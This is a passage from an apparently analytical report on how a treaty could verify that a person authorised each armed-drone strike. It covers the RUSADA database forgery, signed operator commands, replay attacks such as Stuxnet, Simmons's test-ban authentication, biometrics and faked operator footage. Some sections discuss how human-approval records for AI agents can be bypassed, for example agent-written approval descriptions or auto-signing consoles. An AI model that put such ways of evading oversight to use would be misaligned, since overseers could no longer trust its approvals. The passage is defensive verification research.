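The administrator said in a written statement that all of this was maintenance. He said his predecessor had told him to set the server to a random date in 2015 whenever the database became unstable, and that he had seen signs of instability on 17 December. By his account, he accidentally overwrote the database on 22 December, so he restored it from an official backup on 8 January. He said he deleted commands from the logs to avoid running them again by mistake, and deleted files in January as part of a routine clear-out.

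The evidence contradicted much of this account. A report by the security firm Kaspersky, which RUSADA itself had filed, found no signs that the databases were unstable in those weeks. The Russian experts had said he deleted the 450 backups to free space, but about 93% of the disk was already free. They also said he had first copied the backups to his work computer, but the copy of that computer WADA received contained no trace of them. As for the routine clear-out, WADA's experts found no mass deletions at the start of earlier years, and 79% of the deleted files dated from between 2008 and 2017.

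The arbitrators gave the statement very little weight, partly because nobody could question the man who had made it. RUSADA's lawyers reported on the eve of the hearing that he had severe pneumonia, but offered no medical evidence. The arbitrators rejected his account mainly because they found it implausible that, after the two sides had corresponded at length about preserving the data, anyone would make such large changes innocently and not tell WADA. The Court of Arbitration for Sport called the falsification of the messages "breathtaking in its audacity" and took it into account when judging whether the other changes were innocent.

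RUSADA's objections to the evidence were more serious than its explanations. WADA had withheld two files from the whistleblower's copy, saying they could reveal a confidential witness, and did not disclose who had handled the copy before October 2017. Wang argued that without those details nobody could establish that the copy was genuine, and that WADA's experts had assumed it was. The Russian experts added that the copy came from a different database platform and had left no trace on the laboratory's server. RUSADA also pointed out that people had logged in to LIMS remotely hundreds of times until June 2016.

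Those arguments would have been strong if the whistleblower's copy had been the only evidence, but the arbitrators found enough alterations without it to avoid most of the difficulty. They considered the alterations proven under both the ordinary civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than false, and the stricter Swiss standard that RUSADA had argued for. The last recorded remote login was on 9 June 2016, more than two years before the changes.

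RUSADA also had a fair complaint about resources. Wang estimated that a proper analysis would take 1,200 working days, which RUSADA said the timetable did not allow. It cited WADA's own figure of more than 6,000 hours for the investigation. RUSADA could also point out that WADA's experts had admitted they could not tell whether someone had manipulated the raw files from the testing machines. The experts also found no trace to explain how the server's second disk came to contain only zeros.

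In October 2019, during the investigation, the Russian side gave WADA another batch of data, on a hard drive that purportedly held a copy of the administrator's computer and old backups of the database. WADA's experts concluded that someone had fabricated the backups, which contained the planted messages, and had altered data only days before delivery. RUSADA gave no substantive answer and did not rely on the drive. Each new false record had to agree with the earlier ones and gave the experts more traces to examine.

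The arbitrators did not establish who had ordered the falsification. They wrote that the Russian authorities had apparently carried it out or requested it, and WADA never claimed that RUSADA was responsible. As Athletics Illustrated (2020) reported, RUSADA's acting head objected that the agency had never controlled the database or taken part in its transfer. The arbitrators held RUSADA liable anyway, because it had accepted a duty to secure authentic data, whoever possessed it. According to Doping.nl's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, the arbitrators' orders were to last two years, rather than the four WADA had requested.

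The Russian Olympic Committee called the decision unfair, saying Russian athletes and sports bodies had suffered for something nobody had accused them of doing, the Sports Integrity Initiative reported. RUSADA strongly disagreed with the decision but chose not to appeal. Its previous director general, however, had written in 2019 that his organization had been "betrayed" by those responsible for its recovery, and asked why anyone would change the database to protect fallen athletes.

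### From the laboratory to the control station

The whistleblower's copy mattered most at the beginning, when it gave WADA grounds to demand the original. Investigators later used it to decide where to look, and the leftover traces then supplied proof that did not depend on an anonymous source. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) suggested that Russia's manipulation might never have been discovered if WADA had not made the compromise that let RUSADA back in. This is plausible, because the compromise gave the inspectors access to the server.

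WADA would also have had less to work with if the forger had only deleted the incriminating results. The false messages were useless to Russia until somebody presented them, so the minister's letter pointed investigators to them. A state that fabricated Operator A's command would likewise have to produce the record to benefit from it.

If WADA had held a hash of the database since 2015, it could have detected the changes at once and at almost no cost. The whistleblower's copy contained the data itself, so it could also show what had changed and that the changes protected athletes. A treaty organization that held only hashes could prove tampering from a mismatch, but could not learn what the record used to contain.

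Inspectors would find it harder to obtain such leftover traces from a weapon. WADA took complete images of the disks, including space that the computers had marked as empty. The saved segment of an engagement record would contain no such traces, so an inspector could not search it for a deleted script or an earlier draft of the command. Glass boxes that inspectors could image in full would give them access closer to what WADA had in the Moscow case, though armed forces would probably resist this.

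Timing would also favor a careful forger. The people in Moscow had a few weeks to rewrite thousands of old entries in a database that numbered and logged everything. The recording state could prepare its method long beforehand and would need to falsify only one short segment, before the glass box computed its hash, which would leave fewer inconsistencies to find. The state's clock might still be wrong, as the administrator's was, and an outside source of time would make that easier to detect.

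WADA spent 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, investigating a single laboratory whose records it already had reason to doubt. A treaty organization could investigate a few disputed attacks on that scale, but not every record it drew at random.

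## Signed operator commands and protection against replay

The planted message in the Moscow database bore Rodchenkov's name, but it contained nothing that only he could have produced. Anyone who could write to the table could add a message under anyone's name. If Operator A digitally signed each engagement command with a secret key that only A held, a forger could not add a command under A's name to the record of the 14:03 attack without using that key.

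Gubrud and Altmann left signatures out of their scheme, so the closest designs come from civilian software. Companies now let AI agents spend money and send emails, and they want proof that a person approved these actions.

### What the operator would sign

Passkeys let people log in to websites with a phone instead of a password. At each login, the website sends the phone a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The phone signs the challenge with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against the public key it stored when the user registered. A thief who copies the signed response can't use it to log in later, because the next login will have a different challenge.

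*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a similar signed statement for AI agents. It contains the identity of the service that the agent is calling, the service's challenge, a counter that must rise with every use, and the action the agent is about to take. An engagement command built along these lines might contain the following:

| Part | In the 14:03 command | What a checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
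| Operator key | The identifier of A's public key | A register of operators' public keys |
| Weapon | The drone's serial number | The drone that fired |
| Target data | A hash of the video frame in which A marked the target | The frame stored on the drone |
| Time | 14:03:25.1 | The drone's clock |
| Counter | 218 | The last number accepted from A's key, 217 |
| Challenge value | A random number sent to the console at 14:03:20 | The value that the issuer recorded |

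The console would hash all these parts together, and A's key would sign the hash. With RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, a drone can check a signature that it could not have produced. The public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the secret key is a third number, d. The signature s of a hash h is the remainder when h^d is divided by n. To check the signature, the drone divides s^e by n and sees whether the remainder is h.

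With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 5 gives the signature 14, which is the remainder when 5^7 (78,125) is divided by 33. The drone computes 14^3 (2,744), divides it by 33, and gets back the remainder 5. Anyone could find d here by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, and nobody has a practical way to factor such a number with existing computers.

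A drone under human control would make these comparisons before firing, and an inspector could repeat most of them months later. In autonomous mode the drone would skip them, so signed commands cannot prevent an autonomous attack. They are still useful as evidence, because the state would later have to produce a command that passes the inspector's checks.

*Agent Authenticator* also separates standing permission from approval of a single action. A person can sign a mandate that lists what the agent may do, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission expires. Each of the agent's later statements carries two markers, one for acting within the mandate and one for human approval of the specific action. If the agent sets the marker for human approval, the person must also sign the statement's hash. This would keep the commander's 13:30 approval of a map square separate from a command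 to attack one vehicle. A state could not turn one into the other by editing a log, because it would need a new signature.

### What a valid signature establishes

If the signature on the 14:03 command passes verification, an inspector knows that a person or a program applied A's secret key to exactly this data. The signature can be valid even if A was not holding the key, did not see this vehicle, or did not mean to attack it.

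*Witnessd* (2026) illustrates the gap with an example in which Alice signs successive drafts of a document. Her signatures prove that she had the key and stood behind each draft, but she could still have had a language model write the text, made up the earlier drafts afterwards and signed them all. The paper instead looks for evidence of the physical act of writing.

Gubrud and Altmann want the operator and the commander to always keep their physical keys with them. Armed forces have not always respected controls of this kind. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the missiles' codes set to eight zeros until 1977 and that it misled presidents and defense secretaries about this. Others say that the zeros were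 only one of the codes involved.

If Blair was right, the people the code was meant to restrain made it useless while the lock still looked intact. A drone unit under pressure could similarly defeat its own safeguard by leaving A's key in the console for a whole shift. *I-HITL* (2026) addresses this problem with a design for tying human approval to an AI agent's actions, the stronger form of which is meant to work even when the person tries to delegate approval to the agent. The usual way to prevent use of a borrowed key is to require biometric unlocking.

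A could also hold the key, press the button and still not have seen the vehicle that the drone attacked. A relies on the console to compute the hash of the target image and pass it to the key. If the console showed A one vehicle and passed on the hash of another, the signature would be valid and A would be honestly mistaken about which vehicle it covered. Computer scientists call this the "what you see is what you sign" problem. *I-HITL* finds it in a current product from the identity company World that lets people approve an agent's actions through an app. The app displays a description that the agent wrote, and nothing ties that description to the proof of approval.

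Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten programs that run AI agents and, judging by their interfaces, found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify. They then built a gateway that turns each proposed action into a fixed description, draws the approval card from that description, and has the user's phone sign the description's hash. The gateway carries out only the action in the stored description, so the card, the signature and the action all come from the same data.

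A control station could work the same way if one sealed unit drew the target on A's screen, computed the hash and sent the command. But Pollishetty and Cargill argue that an approval adds protection only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce it. A state that owns the drone, the console and the sealed unit would not meet that condition unless someone else helped build or control the unit.

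It is harder still to establish whether A meant this attack. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a system can estimate what a user wants before it acts but can never verify that estimate afterwards, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. The paper therefore objects to the name of Mastercard and Google's "Verifiable Intent" standard. The paper would have systems report a pass or fail on whether an action followed the rules and, separately, a score for how well the action matched what the user wanted, openly marked as uncertain.

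A treaty organization could report its findings in the same form, saying that the signature on the 14:03 command passed verification and that its own confidence that A had chosen the target was, for example, moderate. The accused state would dispute the second finding. Separate findings still seem better than a single verdict of "authorized", which would make the judgment about who chose the target look as certain as the signature check.

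Commercial systems have not solved the problem even where the parties cooperate. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found few documented systems that reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it later. They also note that an agent may hold a valid credential but lack authority for a particular request.

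### When the state issues the keys

The most serious objection is that A may never have been the only one with the key. In an armed force, the state would normally generate A's private key, load it into a physical token and keep the list of which public key belongs to whom. If the state kept a copy of the private key, it could sign any command in A's name. An inspector could not tell those signatures from ones made with A's token, because the key is the same.

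Tokens can generate their own keys and never release them, which makes the keys much harder to copy. This helps only if the state did not design the token to leak its key and cannot list a second key under A's name. A treaty organization could guard against a second key by keeping its own register of operators' public keys. A key that first appeared after the 14:03 attack would then prove nothing about that attack. Inspectors could also watch operators generate their keys, although the state could still take the token from A the next day and give it to someone else.

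Signed commands would be more useful against forgers acting without the state's approval than against the state itself. If subpostmasters had held their own keys, Fujitsu's engineers could not have entered transactions that passed as the subpostmasters' own. Similarly, to forge an operator's command, a contractor with access to the control software or a squadron trying to hide a mistake from its headquarters would need a key it did not have. A government that wanted to comply with the treaty would therefore have reason to adopt signatures, even though they would do little to convince other governments that suspected it.

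Even with signatures, a state could disown a genuine command that it regrets by claiming that someone stole A's key. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, dealt with this possibility in *The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986). The cheat in an exchange of messages, he pointed out, may be an outsider who tampers with the line, a sender who disowns a message he sent, or a receiver who invents a message and tries to convince a third party that it is real.

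### Sensors for parties that expect each other to cheat

Simmons worked on a problem like the one facing the treaty organization. To police a ban on nuclear tests, each superpower would have needed seismic sensors on the other's territory. The monitoring country would worry that the host might forge the readings. The host would worry that the sensors were sending out more than readings, and that the monitoring country might falsely report a test.

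Simmons described an ordinary US military system in which the sender and the receiver hold matching sealed packets from the National Security Agency, each containing a short random code. The sender opens a packet, adds the code to the end of the message and encrypts both. The receiver opens the matching packet and checks that the decrypted message ends with the same code. A forger who has to guess an r-bit code succeeds once in 2^r attempts, or about once in a million for 20 bits. But both sides know the code, so either could have written the message, and neither can prove to an outsider that the other did.

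*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that if a test-ban sensor used one secret key, a host with that key could forge messages as well as read them. The monitor would therefore have to withhold the key until each message had been sent, and until then the host would have to trust that the message contained nothing but the sensor reading. With separate keys for encryption and decryption, the host can hold the decryption key from the start and read every message before passing it on, but cannot forge one. In one of Simmons's examples, a genuine message is a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros, so a random forgery would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to an acceptable message.

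This protected the monitor from the host, but a monitor that knew the encryption key could still fabricate a reading of an explosion and accuse the host of testing. One remedy was to have the sensor package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever knew them. Neither side could then claim that a defector had taken the keys.

In 1988, after nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons announced what he considered a complete technical solution. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes chaining two or more authentication channels. In outline, each party contributes a signing unit with its own secret key. The host's unit signs a reading, the monitor's unit signs the result, and a third country's unit may sign that. A reading counts as authentic only if every signature is valid, so a forger would need every party's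 key.

Each party has to trust only the part of the chain it supplied, and the parties can forge a reading undetected only if all of them collude. The data can stay open to everyone. If the host published its own key to cast doubt on an embarrassing reading, the other signatures would still be valid, and an arbiter who trusted none of the parties could check them.

Seismic monitoring has since adopted signatures, though not necessarily Simmons's full chain. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but it has a working network of monitoring stations that host countries own and operate. In the Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members and at all critical stations. Public keys suit such a treaty because every member can check the data without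 gaining the ability to forge it. The stations now sign the data they send to the treaty's headquarters in Vienna.

### From ground motion to a human decision

Applying Simmons's chain to the control station would address much of the objection about keys. Suppose A's token signed the 14:03 command, and a unit supplied by the treaty organization and sealed inside the glass box signed the result. Even if the state copied A's key, it could not add a command to the record a week later, because it would lack the organization's signature.

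But the paper assumes that the parties already have a suitable system for collecting data and can cheat only by manipulating the data. This is reasonable for ground motion. The sensor sits in a steel tube in a drill hole filled with concrete, so a host that wanted false readings would have to change how the ground shakes around it. Stations in other countries would also pick up the waves from any large explosion.

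A control station has nothing comparable. Its sensor is a switch, which the state can have someone press at any time, and no foreign instrument would record the press. The chain would sign a record that someone pressed the switch at 14:03:25.1 with A's token in the console, even if that person was a clerk who had not looked at the screen. The scheme therefore protects the data from the switch onwards, while the dispute in the 14:03 case is mostly about what happened before that point.

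The partial protection is still worth having. If both signatures were required, the state could not write the command whenever it liked. It would have to stage a button press during each autonomous attack, so it would need someone at a console who could have nominally approved the target anyway. If the drone also carried a second sealed unit that stored the signed command on arrival, staging would become harder during jamming, when the state needs it most, because a press in the control station would not reach the drone before the missile left.

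Armed forces would have reason to refuse a foreign signing unit in their consoles, because its signatures could secretly carry other information. Simmons discovered this risk in signatures for a plan that the United States considered in 1978, as he recounted in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). The plan was to hide a limited number of Minuteman missiles among 1,000 silos and let the Soviet Union verify the number without learning which silos were full. The verification messages would have needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

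A signing unit can leak information through its signatures when a message has more than one valid signature. If there are two, the unit can send a hidden 0 by choosing one and a hidden 1 by choosing the other. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo among a thousand, and a few dozen could give the position of a drone control station. A signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message removes this channel, but convincing a defense ministry that the unit had no other way to leak would take longer.

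If the recording state built the unit instead, the treaty organization would have to worry about a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the device give false results only when someone triggers it. Ordinary tests would not find it, because the device works correctly until then. Kouzes and Fuller (2001) described this risk in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, writing about radiation detectors that Russia might supply for checking its own plutonium. They recommended simple hardware, even an older processor if it had fewer unnecessary features, and complete documentation of the software.

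They also thought random selection might be the most powerful safeguard. If the state supplies 20 glass boxes, ten of them rigged, and inspectors dismantle five at random, the chance that none of the five is rigged is 252 in 15,504, or about 1.6%. A single rigged box would go undetected three times out of four, but if the organization also assigned the boxes at random, the state could not know which console would receive it. The method needs spare boxes and secure storage, and inspectors would have to repeat some checks after every repair.

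*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) separates confidence in the equipment from confidence that the data came from that equipment, in the designated time window, without later alteration. Signatures mainly support confidence in the data, while dismantling sample boxes supports confidence in the equipment. An engagement record would need both. Buried sensors stayed in place, but control stations may be trucks or containers that move with a unit, which makes it much harder for inspectors to be sure that nobody has opened the equipment since their last visit.

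### Presenting the 11:40 command at 14:03

A signature alone would not stop the state from presenting A's genuine 11:40 command, which was against a different vehicle, as the authorization for the 14:03 engagement. The 11:40 signature remains valid however often someone presents it. Simmons's 1986 definition of authentication therefore included checking that a message does not repeat one the receiver has already accepted.

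Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used replay to hide its sabotage. Ralph Langner, a German control systems engineer who analyzed its code, found that one part recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it interfered with the plant's valves. The operators' screens and the software that should have raised the alarm both received these genuine but outdated readings. Other parts changed the centrifuges' speed, and Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010.

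Signing the sensor readings would not have stopped the playback, because a recorded reading would still carry its valid signature. The sensor could have prevented this by signing each pressure reading together with a new random number, provided that the infected controller did not choose the numbers. Earlier recordings would not have contained the new number.

In the drone example, the challenge value for 14:03 would differ from the one A signed at 11:40. If each is a random 128-bit number, the chance that they match is about 1 in 3 × 10^38. The state also could not write the new value into the old command, because changing any part of the signed data invalidates the signature.

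The counter provides a second check that needs no random numbers. The 11:40 command carried number 217, so the next one must carry 218. Reusing 217 would expose the replay, and a jump to 219 would lead an inspector to ask for the missing record. This only works if the state cannot reset the counter, so the treaty organization would need to compare the numbers with those it copied on earlier visits.

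The target image links the command to what was in front of the weapon. A's signature at 11:40 covers the hash of a frame showing the morning's vehicle, and the drone's stored video from 14:03 does not contain that frame. To pass this check, the state would also have to alter the drone's data to match. That would be easier if both records passed through one console, as Altmann proposes for weapons that destroy themselves.

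Protection against replay depends on who issues the challenge. In a passkey login, the website has good reason to pick a fresh number because it wants the protection. The owners of the Natanz plant had the same incentive, since they were the ones being deceived. In the weapons case, the owner is the suspected deceiver, and the inspector who needs protection is not there at 14:03.

If the state's drone issues the challenge, the state can make it reissue the number from 11:40, and the replayed signature will match. The state can also choose a number at 09:00 and have A sign it then, giving it a signed command ready for any later attack. The state would still have to forge the video, but the challenge would no longer add any protection.

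A treaty organization could instead fill each glass box with random values during an inspection, much as the National Security Agency sealed its codes into packets. The box would release one value for each engagement, and inspectors could later check that every released value matched a known attack. An unmatched value would suggest that the state had collected a command for later use. This again depends on how well the box resists tampering, since a state that could read the values early could have A sign them in advance.

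The organization could also issue each value live, but every request would warn it that an attack was about to happen, and Altmann rejects live monitoring for similar reasons. Using random values that an outside source publishes at fixed times would remove the need for requests, and those values can also help date a command.

Even a challenge from outside does not prevent two kinds of forgery. The first is backdating. The challenge shows that A's key signed after the value became available, but not how long after, so a backdated command that A signs at 14:05 can carry the right challenge, counter and image, with only the time false. The second is automatic signing. If the console software has A's key available and answers each challenge as it arrives, every check will pass while A is out of the room. The replay checks would show that something with A's key answered for this target on this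 occasion, but not who was holding the key.

### Receipts from the receiving side

In the schemes described so far, only the sender signs. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that an AI agent's own log is poor evidence of what the agent did, and that the service it contacts should sign a receipt instead. The service signs with its own key, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a public log that independent witnesses countersign. Producing a receipt took about half a millisecond on a laptop, and each receipt was less than half a kilobyte, which a drone could easily handle.

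For the 14:03 attack, the drone's box would sign for the command on receipt, recording which command arrived and its hash before the missile left. The drone would then have a trace of an earlier command, which Gubrud and Altmann's scheme does not provide. If the drone attacked on its own, the box would have no command to sign for at that point, and the state would have to falsify the drone's record as well as the console's.

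Figuera's design depends on the receiver being independent of the suspect. He assumes that at least one service is honest and accepts that receipts cannot expose what all the services fabricate together. A dishonest service can also sign a past event again as if it had happened twice, and an agent that contacts no service leaves no receipts. The drone and the control station belong to the same state, so they are not independent of each other in the way a bank and its customer are. A commercial satellite operator that relayed the link would be a better witness, although it would normally see only encrypted traffic and could not tell whether it contained a command.

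A state at war loses drones, however, along with the receipts on board. If the drone came down in enemy territory an hour after the 14:03 attack, the enemy could give the drone's box to the treaty organization. The signatures would help show that the enemy had not forged the receipts, as long as it could not extract the secret key from the box. If the state later fabricated a command, it would risk contradicting receipts it no longer held.

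Figuera says that no service issues his receipts yet and that none has a reason to. He considers this the design's most fundamental limit, since receipts are useful only if services choose to provide them. A treaty could make receipts compulsory for weapons.

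## Tying a command to a person's body and behaviour

A signature on the 14:03 command would not show who was using Operator A's key. Biometric binding is meant to close this gap by linking a command to a trait of the person who gives it, such as a fingerprint, a face or a way of moving the controls, so that having the key is no longer enough.

The most familiar use of biometrics is to unlock a key. A's token would sign only after a sensor had read A's fingerprint, much as a phone releases a passkey after a face scan. That check happens once, so it gives no evidence of who is at the console an hour later. Continuous authentication repeats the check through the shift, usually with a camera on the operator's face. A system can also recognize operators by how they handle the sticks and switches, which needs no extra sensor because the console already receives those signals.

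Singandhupe, La and colleagues derived the encryption key for a drone's radio link from the electrical activity of the user's brain (*Securing a UAV Using Individual Characteristics From an EEG Signal*, 2017). A treaty that prohibited control by brain-computer interface, as Gubrud and Altmann suggested, might also have to prohibit this method, because inspectors would struggle to confirm that a headset worn for identification did not also issue commands.

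### How often the checks go wrong

A biometric system compares a fresh reading with a stored template and scores their similarity. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the system accepts any score above it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that it rejects. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Developers often quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

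The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known official tests of face recognition, the *Face Technology Evaluations*, which include a track for verifying identity. According to Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, that track covered six scenarios as of October 2026, with images ranging from mugshots and visa photos to pictures taken at border crossings and kiosks. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives results from a 2026 round with more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm that ranked 112th at comparing border-crossing pictures wrongly rejected 1.08% of pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in a million pairs showing different people.

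Those are very good figures for a single check. If a console repeated the check every ten seconds for an eight-hour shift, it would make 2,880 comparisons, and a 1.08% false non-match rate would produce about 31 false alarms. They would come in clusters, when A turned away or the light was bad. An armed force would not accept a weapon that locked up 31 times a shift, so it would want some tolerance or an override. Either would leave parts of the shift when nobody had confirmed who was there.

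Face recognition can be much less reliable in the field than in a test. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh, 2026) describes control software that makes a small commercial drone obey hand gestures only after recognizing its operator's face. The face check had an equal error rate of 0.32% on 13,410 still images. With the same threshold in flight, it rejected the right person in 7.3% of 684 frames because of compression, blur and lighting in the drone's video.

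They then chose a much stricter threshold, reasoning that a false match gives the wrong person control, while a false rejection only means repeating a gesture. This raised rejections to 35.1% of frames. Withdrawing access only after three low-scoring frames in a row reduced that to 19.3%. A fixed camera in a control station should do better than one on an 87-gram drone, though the same gate still rejected 9.2% of frames when the drone was on the ground.

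Salih and colleagues' design has another limit that would carry over to a weapon. The system checks that the operator's face and a hand are in view, but not that the hand is the operator's. They write that the gate establishes "operator presence rather than command provenance". A camera in the control station could likewise confirm that A was in the chair while a colleague pressed the button or software issued the command.

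### When the suspect owns the sensor

A false match rate of one in a million means that an honestly run system would mistake about one in a million strangers for A when they show their own faces. It doesn't cover fabrication by the state that keeps the records. That state enrols the operators, so it can store someone else's face under A's name. It also holds A's template and probably years of pictures of A, and it runs the computer that writes "match" in the log.

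In a presentation attack, someone deceives the camera by putting a false object, such as a mask or a photograph, in front of it. In an injection attack, someone feeds the system prepared images in place of the camera's output.

Standards for presentation attacks are looser than the headline error rates suggest. A 2024 NIST draft recommended that systems accept fewer than 15% of such attacks, according to comments from FaceTec, a face verification vendor that asked for a limit of zero. A system could meet that recommendation and still accept one such attack in ten, even if it accepted only one chance lookalike in a million.

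Injection is the newer concern. The final guidelines of 2025 added controls against it, mainly because of deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes first full digital identity guidelines update since 2017*. Laboratories test for the two attacks separately, and iProov (2025), another vendor, announced that it had passed both kinds of test. Injection matters far more for engagement records, because a state that controls the connection between the camera and the computer doesn't need to fool the camera with a mask.

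Commercial injection defenses address a related problem. A bank that checks a new customer's face through the customer's own phone also relies on a sensor that belongs to the person being checked. But the bank can ask the customer to turn their head during the check, and few customers could rebuild a phone to fake the result. The inspector receives a file months later, too late for such a test, from a state whose laboratories may be able to rebuild the sensor.

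The treaty organization could enrol the operators itself by photographing them and comparing those pictures with the face in the record. This would prevent the state from swapping templates, but not from injecting images of the real A. Armed forces would also be reluctant to give foreigners a list of their drone operators with photographs.

### Recognizing pilots by their control signals

A person's way of flying seems harder to imitate than a face, and several experiments have tested whether software can recognize it. In *Continuous authentication of UAV flight command data using behaviometrics* (2017), five people flew a small drone by hand while researchers captured 22,402 of their commands. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified the pilots with 76% to 88% accuracy. *Drone Pilot Identification by Classifying Radio-Control Signals* (2018) tested 20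 trained pilots on three set routes. A random forest was right about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, but its accuracy varied with the route.

In *Identifying drone operator by deep learning and ensemble learning*, Alkadi, Al-Ameri and colleagues (2021) added readings from the drone's motion sensors to the control signals. Their LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, identified the pilot out of 19 with 97% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 73% when the person at the controls was an intruder not in its training data.

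*Task-Incremental Learning for Drone Pilot Identification Scheme* (2023) tested 15 students, five of them from a model aircraft team, on two types of drone. Each student flew ten times in each setting, and the researchers trained on the first eight flights and tested on the last two. Average accuracy was between about 94% and 96%, but for one pilot it was only 73.54%. The researchers suspect that wind changed how that pilot flew. They also showed that adding new pilots can make a program worse at recognizing earlier ones, which would matter to any unit that rotates its staff. With one standard updating method, accuracy fell from 98.11% with seven pilots to 61.52% with 15, while the researchers' own method lost less accuracy.

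These systems recognize people by how they fly, but an engagement command may be a single button press. The 2023 system judged blocks of 64 one-second averages, or about a minute of flight, whereas Gubrud and Altmann's record covers little more than the moments before the command. A method for remote operators in general can work with much less data. *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (2020) treats gestures as words and a task as a sentence with a known grammar. The method detected attempts at impersonation. With one-second samples, its accuracy was more than 70% in a virtual-reality task and 81% in surgical tasks, so even in the surgical tasks nearly one judgment in five was wrong.

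All of this work assumes that a pilot's habits are stable. Schraeder set out to test that assumption in a 2026 student project at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *Quantitative Analysis of a Single Operator's Flight Behavior in Simulation*, using 20 simulator flights by one pilot over one course. The abstract gives no result.

A larger problem is that these experiments did not test what a treaty would need. The programs mostly chose among pilots they had been trained to recognize, while an inspector wants to know whether any person gave the command at all. The programs also learned from genuine samples. *PiNcH* (2019), a paper on detecting drones from their network traffic, noted that the earlier pilot study assumed trustworthy recordings of each pilot existed, but in the 14:03 case the recording state would supply them.

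Even with honest samples, 97% accuracy would mean about 30 false alarms in 1,000 truthful records. A mismatch in handling would justify a closer look at an engagement, but it would not be enough to accuse anyone.

### Copied and generated traces

A simpler use of control signals is to detect copied traces, which doesn't require recognizing the operator. Nobody moves a stick in exactly the same way twice. If the console stored the positions of four controls 50 times a second for ten seconds, each trace would contain 2,000 numbers. Two genuine attacks by A might produce similar curves, but they would almost never match on every number. If the traces from 11:40 and 14:03 did, one would almost certainly be a copy.

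The treaty organization could look for such copies without seeing any traces. If each console hashed the control trace separately from the rest of the record, identical traces would have identical hashes, and a search of the repository would find them. A forger could defeat this check by changing one number, and the organization would then have to request both traces and measure how close they were. Genuine traces could also match if the sticks stayed centered while the drone flew on autopilot, so the check would be informative only for traces with plenty of movement.

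A trace should also match the flight it supposedly controlled. Pilots correct for gusts, and the drone's motion sensors register both the gust and the correction. A trace from another flight would contain corrections for gusts that the sensors did not record. Wind seems to have made one of the 15 students hard to identify, but it could help an inspector tie a trace to a particular flight.

This would work best for small drones that a pilot steers by hand all the way to the target, as many pilots do in Ukraine. Those drones destroy themselves in the attack, so their records depend most heavily on the control station. A detailed record of the pilot's control inputs would partly make up for that. However, the drone's sensor readings would have to reach the station over the link before impact, and the state would hold them too.

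A forger doesn't have to copy real flight data. *DP-GAN* (2023) trained two programs against each other, one generating false flight data and the other learning to identify pilots despite it. The aim was a better identifier, which reached 94.42% and 97.02% accuracy in two settings. But the training also produced a generator of realistic flight data, and a state with a similar tool could create a new trace for every attack. Matching the wind and the drone's movements during a particular attack would be harder, and the accuracy figures don't show whether generated data could do it.

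### Film of the operator's hands

In 2013, when Gubrud and Altmann proposed filming the operator's hands, a convincing fake would have taken skilled work. By 2025, commercial systems such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could generate short, realistic clips from a written description. A small hand movement in an unchanging room, filmed by a fixed camera, is easier to generate than what people usually ask of these systems. A state might not need them, because it could film A pressing the button on a quiet day and use that footage instead.

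Detection has not kept up with fabrication. In Facebook's 2020 public contest for software that spots manipulated videos of people, the winning entry correctly classified about 65% of previously unseen clips. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a later test set of fakes that had circulated online, found that open-source video detectors scored about half as high on a standard measure as they had on older test sets. Much of this research looks for flaws in faces and speech, which are absent from a film of hands.

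Unlike someone judging an anonymous clip, inspectors would know the camera and the room, and they could shoot reference footage during a visit. Every image sensor leaves a faint, fixed pattern of noise in its pictures, so footage that lacked the console camera's pattern would be suspect. However, the state owns the camera and can learn the pattern too.

The film must also agree with the rest of the record. At 30 frames a second, the press should be visible within about a thirtieth of a second of the logged command, and the screen in the shot should match the screen recording. This is easier to fake if the link was working when the drone attacked on its own, because A's screen would have shown the target. The screen recording would then be genuine, and the state would have to fake only the press.

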